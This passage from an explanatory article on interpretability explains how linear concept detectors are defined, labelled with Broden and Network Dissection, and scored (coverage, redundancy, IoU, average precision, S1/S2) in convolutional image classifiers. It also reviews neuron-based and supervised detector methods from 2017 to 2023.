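# Coverage and redundancy of learned concept detectors in image classifiers

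## Concept directions and concept detectors in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "kitchen" or "beach". It computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers, whose meanings are not labelled. A concept detector is a small test that researchers add to a trained classifier to help interpret these numbers. It uses the numbers that one layer produces for a patch of the image to decide whether the patch shows a given concept, such as sky or fur. Researchers use sets of detectors, often with several hundred in a set, to find out which concepts they can read from the network's internal numbers and which of those concepts affect its predictions. Since 2017, they have trained these sets from labelled images, from the structure of unlabelled images and, most recently,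 with help from the classifier's own uncertainty. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) takes this last approach.

### From an image to a grid of patch embeddings

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides D filters, each a small array of weights, over its input. At each position, every filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and sums the products, so the output is a grid with a list of D numbers in each cell. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, treat each cell as one sample from a D-dimensional space. The list in a cell is a patch embedding, written x.

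The widely used network ResNet18 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a final grid of 7 by 7 cells with D = 512, so one image yields 49 patch embeddings. Each cell lines up with a tile of 32 by 32 pixels, but the word "patch" is slightly loose because pixels well outside the tile also affect the cell's embedding through the stacked layers.

The layers above the grid turn it into a prediction. ResNet18 averages the 49 embeddings into one, computes a weighted sum of its 512 entries for each class, and passes the sums through a softmax, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one. VGG16, an older design, has three fully connected layers in the same place. Doumanoglou and colleagues treat everything above the chosen layer as a single function from the grid to the class probabilities. This lets a researcher alter some embeddings, run only the upper part of the network, and see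 how the prediction changes.

Entropy measures how uncertain that prediction is. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and its maximum is log₂ K, when all K classes are equally likely. With two classes, a 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits and an even split gives 1 bit. A network that classifies images into the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset can reach about 8.5 bits. Entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread, so a wrong prediction can still have very low entropy.

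### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent a concept, such as "sky", as a direction in the space of embeddings, and that an embedding lies further along that direction the more of the concept is present. Training does not require a classifier to represent concepts in a form that a simple test can detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which often work very well. These are single-layer classifiers that researchers train on the embeddings of a network whose own weights stay fixed.

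How much that proves depends on which form of the hypothesis is meant. The strong form, that all the features a network uses lie along straight directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak form, that only some features lie along straight directions, is close to unfalsifiable, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend making the claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time, and stating whether it means that the feature is readable from the embedding or that the rest of the network uses it. A successful probe or a concept detector, however accurate, supports only the claim that the feature is readable.

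*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports the best broad test for vision models. It covers 46 image encoders, including convolutional and supervised ones, and ten concept changes such as "two to three" or "clean to dirty". Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, the researchers matched each picture of a 2 with a nearby picture of a 3. They then checked whether the differences between the paired embeddings pointed the same way more than random differences did, and found that they did in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When they tried the direction from one kind of image on another, for instance from digits to raised fingers, only 52.2% of 13,984 tests beat the random baseline. This share varied widely between concepts, and was 99.3% for "dog to horse" but 18.3% for "dry to wet".

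The results are limited because the study used one embedding per image, from the end of the network, rather than patch embeddings. Beating a random baseline is also a low standard. In one supervised network, the average cosine between the individual digit differences and their common direction was 0.45, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Objects seem to be easier to represent with a single direction than properties are. For a property like wetness, one direction may not work across all pictures, in which case a set of detectors could need several for what a person would call one concept.

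### The detector

A concept detector applies the linear idea directly. For a patch embedding x it computes

y = σ(w·x − b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The vector w has D entries, like x. The dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far x extends in the direction of w, scaled by the length of w. The number b is a threshold. The sigmoid function σ maps the difference w·x − b to a value y between 0 and 1, which can be read as the degree of confidence that the patch shows the concept. If w·x is 2, y is about 0.73 when b is 1 and about 0.27 when b is 3.

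The embeddings for which w·x = b have y = 0.5 and form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. The direction of w sets the tilt of this surface, and b, for a given w, sets its position. Multiplying w and b by the same positive factor does not move the surface, but a factor above 1 makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper, and a factor below 1 makes it more gradual.

Running one detector over every grid cell gives a coarse map of where the concept appears in the image. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas give the example of five detectors, for car, plane, sky, red and white. A patch from the door of a red car should activate the "car" and "red" detectors and leave the other three below threshold. Even with several hundred detectors, only a handful should activate on such a patch.

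### Why reading and writing need different directions

It would be natural to assume that the direction w, which reads a concept from an embedding, is also the direction in which an embedding moves when more of the concept is present. In general it is not, and a small model is enough to see why. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the concept and a part that does not:

x = αs + βd.

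Here s is the signal direction and α is the amount of the concept in the patch. The vector d is the distractor direction, and β is its amount, which varies from patch to patch regardless of the concept. For example, in two dimensions with s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), a patch with α = 2 and β = 3 has the embedding 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3).

The dot product of x = (5, 3) with w = (1, −1) is 5 − 3 = 2, the correct value of α. This method works for any β, because w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. The vector w is 45 degrees from s, and projecting x onto s instead gives 5, which is α + β.

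Now try to add the concept to the patch. One step along s leads to (6, 3), which corresponds to α = 3 with β still at 3. One step along w leads to (6, 2), which corresponds to α = 4 and β = 2. The concept has increased, but the distractor has changed as well, and if the classifier's prediction shifts there is no telling which of the two was responsible. So w is the decoding direction, for reading, and s is the encoding direction, for writing. (Much of the literature calls w a "filter", which has nothing to do with the filters of a convolutional layer.)

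The three vectors come from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which builds on an argument from brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). The earlier paper describes a hypothetical case with two measurement channels. One records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally strong weights even though the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In the paper's next example, two conditions differ only in the first channel, and the second channel on its own has a correlation of just 0.04 with the condition. The optimal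 classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because this cancels shared noise and raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

The distractor largely determines w. In the two-dimensional case, w has to be perpendicular to d, so turning d also turns w, whereas turning s changes only the length or sign of w, as Kindermans and colleagues point out. The directions of w and s coincide if d is perpendicular to s. There is little reason to expect this inside a classifier, because the distractor for one concept includes the signals of all the others. For example, the distractor for a sky detector includes the signals for trees and buildings.

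Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this in trained networks. To measure a concept's true direction, they planted concepts in the images: a printed timestamp on some skin-lesion photographs, extra brightness in some hand X-rays, and class-defining body parts on synthetic birds. They compared versions of the same image with and without the concept to see which way the embedding moved. They then estimated this direction in two ways, using the weight vector of a linear classifier (a decoding direction) and the difference between the average embeddings with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights separated the two groups better, as the small model predicts. The experiment does not show how large the gap is for concepts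 that nobody planted, such as sky, where no paired images exist.

Users therefore need w to find where a concept appears in an image, and s to find how the prediction responds to the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the two as a pair, and estimate s without labels from how the embeddings vary together with the readings of w.

### Broden, and what makes a set of detectors useful

Detectors learned without labels have no names. Naming them, or checking any detector, requires images in which people have marked which concepts appear and where. The usual choice is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing collections in *Network Dissection* (2017). It has 63,305 images, according to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), and labels for 1,197 concepts.

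| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

The category counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists a total of 1,197 beside them. The difference is presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

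Several features of Broden affect every score based on it. Scene and texture labels cover the whole picture, so every patch of a kitchen photograph counts as "kitchen", including a patch that shows only a window. Only 682 of the 1,189 concepts that *Net2Vec* (2018) found usable had pixel-level labels. The number of examples also varies widely, from a few dozen images for a typical scene to tens of thousands for a colour. Finally, a detector can score only on concepts in Broden, so one that responds reliably to something else scores poorly, a limit that Bau and colleagues acknowledge.

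Suppose an engineer uses a set of concept detectors to explain why a scene classifier mistakes some offices for classrooms. The detectors have to be accurate, because if the one named "blackboard" also responds to dark windows, the explanation will be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. They also have to respond to most of the image. If half the patches set off no detector, the explanation leaves out those patches, which may contain the cause of the mistake. The detectors should also not repeat one another. If five of them respond to the same patch of desk, the engineer has to work out whether they detect five concepts or the same one five times, and the desk's influence on the prediction may be split among them.

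Precision, coverage and redundancy measure how well a set of detectors meets these three demands, and a set that does well on one can do badly on another. Raising all the thresholds usually makes positive detections more reliable but leaves more patches with none. A detector that responds to everything covers the whole dataset but is useless. Requiring exactly one detector per patch would also be wrong, since a single Broden pixel can be labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

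## How a set of concept detectors is scored

Researchers score detectors by running them over many thousands of patches, but ten patches are enough to show how most of the scores work. Suppose the ten come from beach photographs and the set has three detectors, A, B and C. A detector fires on a patch when its output y is above 0.5.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
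| Detectors that fire | A | A | A | A, B | B | B, C | C | none | none | none |
| What the patch shows | sky | sky | sky | sand | sand | sand | sand | sky | sky | water |

### Coverage and redundancy

Coverage is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires. Here it is 0.7, because no detector fires on patches 8, 9 and 10. Redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire on a patch. The three detectors fire nine times across the ten patches, so redundancy is 9/10 = 0.9.

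The redundancy here is below 1, even though two of the patches set off two detectors each, because the average runs over all ten patches, including the three that set off none. Low redundancy can therefore mean that the detectors rarely overlap, or just that they respond to few of the patches. Dividing by coverage removes the second effect and gives 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 detectors per covered patch. This can change a comparison considerably. On ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues report a redundancy of 1.79 for single neurons and 1.28 for one version of their own method. The neurons cover only 49% of the patches, against 86% for the learned detectors, so the figures per covered patch are about 3.7 and 1.5.

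Redundancy also has a second form, which is useful for checking published numbers. Let a(p, i) be 1 if detector i fires on patch p and 0 if it does not. With N patches,

redundancy = (1/N) Σₚ Σᵢ a(p, i) = Σᵢ [(1/N) Σₚ a(p, i)].

The left-hand version counts patch by patch and the right-hand version detector by detector. The expression in square brackets is the firing rate of detector i, the share of patches on which it fires. Redundancy is therefore the sum of the firing rates, or 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 in the example.

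This matters most for detectors whose thresholds come from a fixed quantile. When Doumanoglou and colleagues turn single neurons into detectors, they set each threshold so that the neuron fires on its top 0.5% of patches. The 2,048 neurons in the last convolutional layer of Inception-v3 should then have a redundancy of about 2,048 × 0.005 = 10.24, and the reported value is 10.29. The match is looser for ResNet18, where the rule predicts 2.56 and the reported value is 1.79. For such a set, redundancy mostly reflects the number of detectors and the chosen quantile, and contains little information about the directions.

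The same check shows a discrepancy for detectors built with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The paper gives a quantile of 0.2 for these detectors, so 1,792 of them would have a redundancy near 358. The reported value for Inception-v3 is about 33, which means the detectors fired on roughly 2% of patches rather than the 20% that quantile implies.

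Neither coverage nor redundancy uses labels. If exactly one detector fired on each patch, both scores would be 1, even if the assignment of patches to detectors were arbitrary, so other scores are needed too.

"Coverage" has a different meaning in research on object discovery. *The Pursuit of Knowledge* (2021) defines it as the fraction of human-labelled objects that the method finds. An object counts as found if the method proposes a box that overlaps the labelled box closely enough. This is closer to recall as the term is used in the next paragraphs.

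### Precision, recall, IoU and average precision

Suppose detector A is labeled "sky". It fires on four patches, three of which show sky, and misses the sky in patches 8 and 9.

- Precision is the share of A's positive patches that show sky: 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of sky patches on which A fires: 3/5 = 0.6.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 here.
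- IoU, intersection over union, divides the patches that are both positive and sky by the patches that are either: 3/6 = 0.5.

For one detector and one fixed set of patches, precision and recall determine the IoU:

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1.

IoU can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which increases with IoU, so F1 and IoU would rank detectors identically on the same patches.

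When F1 and IoU are computed from the same counts, the curve that gives F1 from IoU is concave, so a set's average F1 cannot be higher than the F1 that corresponds to its average IoU. For one set of 960 detectors on EfficientNet, Doumanoglou and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.03, which would limit the average F1 to about 0.06. They report an average F1 of 0.27, so the two scores must come from different counts. F1 is computed from patches and IoU from pixels, but a gap this wide suggests that the images or detectors included in the two averages also differ. The paper's definitions do not settle this, so it would be unwise to convert one column of the results into the other.

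All four scores depend on the threshold b, but average precision (AP) depends only on the order in which the detector ranks the patches. Suppose A gives its highest value of w·x to patch 1, followed by 2, 4, 3, 8, 5, 9, 6, 7 and 10. To calculate AP, we go down this list, compute the precision so far at each sky patch, and average the results. The sky patches are in places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, and AP is 0.85.

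A detector that ranked the patches at random would have an AP close to the share of patches that carry the label, which is 0.5 for sky in this example but could be well below 0.01 for a rare object in Broden. An AP of 0.4 is therefore poor for a label on half the patches but excellent for a label on one patch in a thousand.

### How a detector gets its label

So far A has simply had the label "sky". For a detector trained without labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues choose the name with Network Dissection, the procedure that Bau and colleagues developed for single neurons. It enlarges the detector's coarse map to the resolution of the annotations and compares it, pixel by pixel, with the area that each concept in Broden occupies. For detector i and concept c,

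IoU(i, c) = Σ |Mᵢ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mᵢ ∪ L_c|,

where Mᵢ is the region of an image in which the detector fires, L_c is the region with label c, and the vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so an image in which the concept fills the frame carries more weight than one in which it is a speck. Because Broden combines collections with different kinds of annotation, Bau and colleagues include only images that have at least one label from the same category as c. Otherwise a texture detector would lose points on images in which nobody had labelled textures.

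The detector gets the label with the highest IoU. Some of the roughly 1,200 labels will fit a detector well by chance, so Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) chose the label on one part of Broden and computed the final score on another, which exposes most of these accidental matches.

IoU is a sensible way to choose the label because precision would favour the broadest label available. In the example, all ten patches come from beach photographs, so all ten also carry the scene label "beach". A has a precision of 1 for "beach" but an IoU of only 4/10 = 0.4, so it is labelled "sky", which has an IoU of 0.5.

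Sometimes a detector still gets the broad label. One that fires only on the tiles behind a cooker, for which Broden might have no better match, could be named "kitchen". Its precision would be close to 1 and its recall very low, because scene labels cover whole images. This is a concern for networks that classify scenes. In one set of 512 detectors for ResNet18, 236 of the 407 that Doumanoglou and colleagues count as interpretable have scene names. High precision in such a set is partly evidence that the detectors fire in the right kind of picture, and it does not show that they respond to one thing within it.

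A detector counts as "interpretable" here if its IoU is above 0.04. The cut-off comes from Bau and colleagues, who found that other values changed the number of interpretable detectors but not the ranking of networks. A detector with precision and recall of 0.08 passes with an IoU of 0.042, although 92% of its positive patches are wrong, while one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.03 fails with an IoU of 0.030. The second detector could still be a reliable test for one variety of a common concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues show EfficientNet detectors that fall below the cut-off even though, in many cases, their patches clearly show a single concept. The count of interpretable detectors is therefore biased towards those that cover a sizeable part of some Broden label.

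Another source of bias is that each detector keeps only its best label, even though, as Bau and colleagues note, one neuron can pass the cut-off for several concepts. *CFM* (2026), which presents a vision model whose concepts align with language, uses scores that avoid this choice. One takes the best IoU that any concept achieves for a human label in each image. Another uses entropy to measure how widely a concept's activation spreads over all the labels in an image. If A responded equally strongly to its four patches, and they formed one image, three quarters of its activation would fall on sky and one quarter on sand, for an entropy of 0.81 bits. A detector that fired only on sky would have an entropy of zero. But even a good detector for "red" would have high entropy if the dataset labelled only objects, because its activation would spread over cars, flowers and shirts.

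*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examines a related setting in which a neuron's label can be a logical formula such as "blue and not water". Longer formulas can artificially raise the IoU. Choosing labels by a different criterion did not solve the problem. In one test where other scores were expected to improve, the IoU fell to zero. The work recommends using several scores together.

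### Scores for the whole set

Doumanoglou and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of precision, recall, F1 and AP over the detectors. Each detector counts equally, whether it fires on a few hundred patches or tens of thousands. Each detector also counts equally in the mean IoU (mIoU).

Two further scores, S1 and S2, date from the 2023 paper. S1 starts by counting the detectors whose IoU is at least some threshold ξ. To avoid picking one value of ξ, it takes the area under this count as ξ goes from 0 to 1:

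S1 = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ.

The integral S1 equals the sum of the detectors' IoUs, or the number of detectors times the mIoU. For example, a detector with an IoU of 0.5 adds 1 to the count while ξ is at most 0.5 and nothing at higher thresholds, so it contributes 0.5 to the integral.

S2, the label diversity score, has the same form, but at each ξ it counts the labels for which at least one detector reaches an IoU of ξ. By the same reasoning, each label contributes the IoU of its best detector, and the other detectors with that label add nothing.

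In the example, B and C are both labeled "sand", which applies to patches 4 to 7. B has an IoU of 3/4 = 0.75 and C has 2/4 = 0.5. Adding A's 0.5 for "sky" gives S1 = 1.75. S2 excludes C because B has a higher IoU for "sand", so S2 = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose not to divide S1 by the number of detectors, to compare sets of different sizes in absolute terms. As a result, adding a detector, however bad, can never lower S1 or S2. A thousand detectors with an IoU of 0.04 each have the same S1 as a hundred with an IoU of 0.4 each, so a high S1 needs to be read alongside the mIoU and the size of the set.

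To see how much depends on the threshold, suppose we lower A's threshold just enough to admit patch 8, the next in its ranking, and keep everything else the same, including the direction w.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Redundancy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy per covered patch | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Precision of A | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Recall of A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F1 of A | 0.67 | 0.80 |
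| IoU of A | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| S1 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| S2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| AP of A | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Every score except AP changes. Redundancy gets worse while redundancy per covered patch gets better, because the new firing is on a patch where no detector had fired. Precision rises only by chance, and would have fallen to 0.6 if patch 5 had been next in the ranking.

Comparing two methods that set their thresholds differently is thus partly a comparison of thresholds. If the method with the better scores is also higher in AP, there is better reason to attribute its advantage to its directions. But AP does not measure how well a threshold is placed, so a detector with excellent AP can still give wrong answers in use.

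### Overlapping detectors and shared labels

Detectors can repeat each other by firing on the same patch, as A and B do on patch 4, or by having the same name, even if they never fire together. Redundancy measures only the first kind of repetition.

Suppose two smaller detectors replace A, one that fires on patch 1 and one that fires on patches 2, 3 and 4. Both get the label "sky", with IoUs of 0.2 and 0.33. Coverage and redundancy do not change. The split improves S1 slightly, from 1.75 to 1.78, because the two IoUs add up to more than A's 0.5. It worsens S2, which falls from 1.25 to 1.08, and lowers the average recall of the sky detectors from 0.6 to 0.3.

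In one set of 1,792 detectors that Doumanoglou and colleagues trained for Inception-v3, 1,146 pass the 0.04 cut-off but share only 180 labels, an average of more than six detectors per label. The average is even higher for object names, with 992 detectors for 65 labels. Yet the redundancy is only 2.96, meaning that about three detectors fire on a patch on average. Among the summary scores, only the wide gap between S1 (210) and S2 (26) reflects the shared labels.

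Whether shared labels are a fault depends on what the detectors respond to. Inception-v3 was trained to classify ImageNet, which has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, but Broden has only one label for them, "dog". Twenty detectors labeled "dog" could be useful tests for different breeds, or they could divide one concept arbitrarily, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

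There is some evidence that detectors with the same label respond to different patches. On ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues merged all detectors that shared a label into one, which fired whenever any of its members did. Average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.35, which would not have happened if the detectors had been copies of one another. Average precision-at-threshold fell from 0.81 to 0.73. S2, which counts only the best detector for each label, also fell, from 37.0 to 30.8, so the merged detectors were on the whole worse at outlining their concepts than the best of their members had been. Some of the members probably did not belong under their label.

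Shared labels also complicate comparisons with supervised training, where S1 and S2 are equal because researchers train exactly one detector per label. In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues found that their unsupervised set had a higher S1 than a supervised one but a lower S2. They suggest that a concept may occupy several directions, which a single supervised detector cannot capture. The result would look the same if the unsupervised method had learned many detectors for a few easy concepts.

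### Concepts without a label, and CLIP as a judge

A detector for a concept that Broden lacks scores badly however accurate it is, and annotation errors have a similar but smaller effect. If patch 4 showed a strip of hazy sky that the annotators had marked as sand, A's true precision would be 1 rather than 0.75. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the scores against unsupervised methods, which can find concepts outside the dataset's labels.

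Their remedy is a score that needs no labels. CLIP is a model that its developers trained to match images with text, and it gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. For each detector, the researchers take 100 different images from those in which the detector is most confident, cut out a rectangle around the area where it fires, and compute the CLIP embedding e of each cut-out. The score M is the average distance between two of these embeddings, first over all pairs for one detector and then over all detectors:

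M = average over i of [average over pairs j ≠ k of ‖eⱼ − eₖ‖].

A low M means that a typical detector picks out patches with similar CLIP embeddings. The values in the paper range from about 6 to 8. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the researchers evidently did not normalize the embeddings, and the scale has no natural reference point. They do not report M for randomly chosen patches, which would show how much of the possible improvement a drop from 7.4 to 6.7 represents.

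Sets of detectors with similar precision sometimes differ in M. On VGG16, single neurons and one set of learned detectors have precision of 0.58 and 0.61, but M is 7.50 for the neurons and 6.95 for the learned set. The learned detectors may respond to coherent concepts that Broden lacks. It is equally possible that they are coherent only in their most confident images, since M excludes patches near the threshold and precision counts every positive patch. M also doesn't measure variety, so a set of 500 detectors that all found the same kind of sky would score very well.

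*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a model more directly as the judge. It studies classifiers that make predictions through named concepts, and measures precision as the share of the most influential concepts in an image that OpenAI's GPT-4o judges to be present. This measure does not need a fixed list of labels, but each concept must already have a name, and unsupervised detectors have no names. GPT-4o's errors also affect the score.

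Doumanoglou and colleagues ran no tests with human subjects and treat Broden's annotations and CLIP as substitutes for human judgement. An older experiment gives an idea of how well Broden's annotations serve this purpose. Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 images for each neuron of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, and the researchers attribute the low first figure to Broden having few words for simple colours and textures.

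## Detectors from neurons, labels and matrix factorisation, 2017 to 2023

The simplest concept detectors are a classifier's own neurons, each with a threshold applied to its activation. A patch embedding holds one number per neuron, so reading neuron k is the same as projecting the embedding onto a direction w that has a 1 in place k and 0 everywhere else. The directions for all the neurons form the natural basis of the layer.

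### Neurons with a fixed threshold

The rule that a neuron fires on its top 0.5% of patches comes from Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues record the output a_k of each neuron at every position of every Broden image, and then choose the threshold T_k so that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

The procedure involves no training, but it limits coverage in small layers. The first layer of AlexNet has 96 neurons, which can cover at most 96 × 0.5% = 48% of the patches, even if no two neurons cover the same patch.

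The rule also restricts which labels a neuron can get. If a concept occupies a fraction f of the pixels, and f is above 0.005, the overlap cannot exceed 0.005 and the union cannot be smaller than f, so the IoU is at most 0.005/f. Passing the 0.04 cut-off then requires f to be below 12.5%. In a dataset that was 20% sky, a neuron that fired only on sky would have an IoU of at most 0.025 and would count as uninterpretable. (The limit is approximate, because the score includes only images with labels from the concept's category, and the neuron may fire more or less often in those.)

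A neuron's label depends partly on the quantile. Zhou and colleagues varied the quantile between 0.25% and 4% and found that more neurons matched colours, textures and large regions at looser thresholds. Once the threshold was loose enough, a neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both matched "brown" best. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed some objects.

The number of neurons that match a concept depends on whether people or software do the matching. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), a forerunner of Network Dissection, people described the images that activated each neuron most strongly, and around 60% of the neurons in each layer passed a precision threshold. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted a written description for 194 of 256 neurons, 114 of them as object detectors. *Understanding the Role of Individual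 Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 with 1,825 concepts, using a top 1% threshold and a segmentation model in place of human annotations. The neurons matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than 93 neurons matched these 93 concepts, since several matched "airplane" and several matched "head".

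One of the airplane neurons had an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a threshold on its peak output separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, on images the network was not trained on. A neuron can evidently detect an object in an image even if it outlines the object poorly.

Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so that each new direction was a mixture of all 256 neurons. The rotated layer contains the same information, but the number of distinct concepts it matched fell by 80%. This rules out the idea that any direction is as interpretable as a neuron, but it does not show that neurons are the best directions, since the experiment compared them only with random ones.

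Two further results suggest that the alignment between neurons and concepts is loose. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's output during training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%) but made its neurons much less interpretable. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its internal axes freely. They also found that widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced more matched concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

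### Detectors trained on labels

If a concept is spread over several neurons, the obvious remedy is to learn a direction from labelled examples. Most supervised methods do this by logistic regression, as Doumanoglou and colleagues noted in 2023. For examples x with label t, where t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, they look for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [t log y + (1 − t) log(1 − y)], with y = σ(w·x − b).

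The sum is small when y is close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones. The methods differ mainly in what they use as x and which negative examples they include.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find the CAV for stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, passes both through the network, and trains a linear classifier on one layer's output to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, which is w in the formula above. In some experiments, 30 pictures of the concept were enough.

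For a convolutional network, x is the whole grid flattened into one vector. With ResNet18's final grid, x would have 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 entries. A CAV of this kind can detect whether a picture contains stripes, but it cannot run on one patch at a time to show where the stripes are.

Any two sets of pictures yield some CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train CAVs for each concept many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. For each CAV, they compute the share of a class's images in which a small step along the vector raises the score for that class. They keep the concept only if these shares differ consistently from 0.5. This tests whether the classifier's output responds to the direction, so a CAV could pass and still have poor precision as a detector.

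In *Net2Vec*, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi work at the level of patches. They first apply the Network Dissection thresholds and then learn how to weight the neurons that fire:

M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[a_k > T_k]),

where the bracketed term is 1 if neuron k fires and 0 otherwise. They describe the training loss as a cross-entropy weighted for the size of the concept, which would be

−Σ [α t log M + (1 − α)(1 − t) log(1 − M)].

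Here α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept occupies, so pixels of small objects get more weight. (The formula in the paper has no logarithms, presumably by mistake.)

The learned combinations of neurons did at least as well as the best single neuron for 75.7% of the concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and for 91.6% in the first. Most of the concepts on which a single neuron did better had fewer than 100 training images or were objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. On networks trained with class labels, the combinations' average score was two to four times that of the best single neurons. Performance peaked with 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Around 15% of the neurons in the first layer were the best match for 20 or more concepts, while many neurons were the best match for none.

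Two design choices affect coverage and precision. The formula for M has no threshold b, so a patch on which no neuron fires gets σ(0) = 0.5 whatever the weights are. If this borderline value counts as negative, a set of Net2Vec detectors cannot cover any patch that the single neurons miss. Fong and Vedaldi also trained and scored each segmentation detector only on images that contain its concept, so their results don't show how often a dog detector, for example, would fire in pictures without dogs.

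Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, include such pictures. Their method, IBD, comes closest to the detector defined at the start, because x is an ordinary patch embedding. They shrink Broden's masks to the size of the grid to label each cell, then train one logistic classifier for each of 660 objects and parts. They train the classifiers independently because a cell can carry several labels.

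For most concepts, almost all cells are negative, so a classifier trained on all of them could reach a low loss by predicting "negative" nearly everywhere. Zhou and colleagues resample the data to have 20 negative cells for every positive one, then apply five rounds of hard negative mining. This generally means running the current classifier over the negatives, collecting those it wrongly scores highest, and training again with these included. For a sky detector, random negatives would be mostly furniture and walls, which are easy to reject, while mining would find water, snow and pale ceilings.

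Sampling also moves the threshold. Suppose a concept appears in one cell in 1,000 but in one of 21 training examples. For a well-calibrated classifier trained on random negatives, y = 0.5 means that the embedding is 20 times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. In the full dataset the odds are then 20/999, so a cell at the threshold has about a 2% chance of showing the concept. Hard negatives push the threshold back up, by an amount that is hard to predict. These sampling choices largely determine how often an IBD detector fires, and therefore the coverage and redundancy of the whole set.

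Average precision avoids this problem. Its mean over the concepts was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50, all trained to classify scenes. These values are high, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the share of positive cells in their validation set, so we cannot compare the values with a random baseline.

### What labels buy and what they miss

Labels give each detector a name before training starts and provide a direct measure of error during training. They also allow the detectors for "car" and "wheel" to fire on the same patch.

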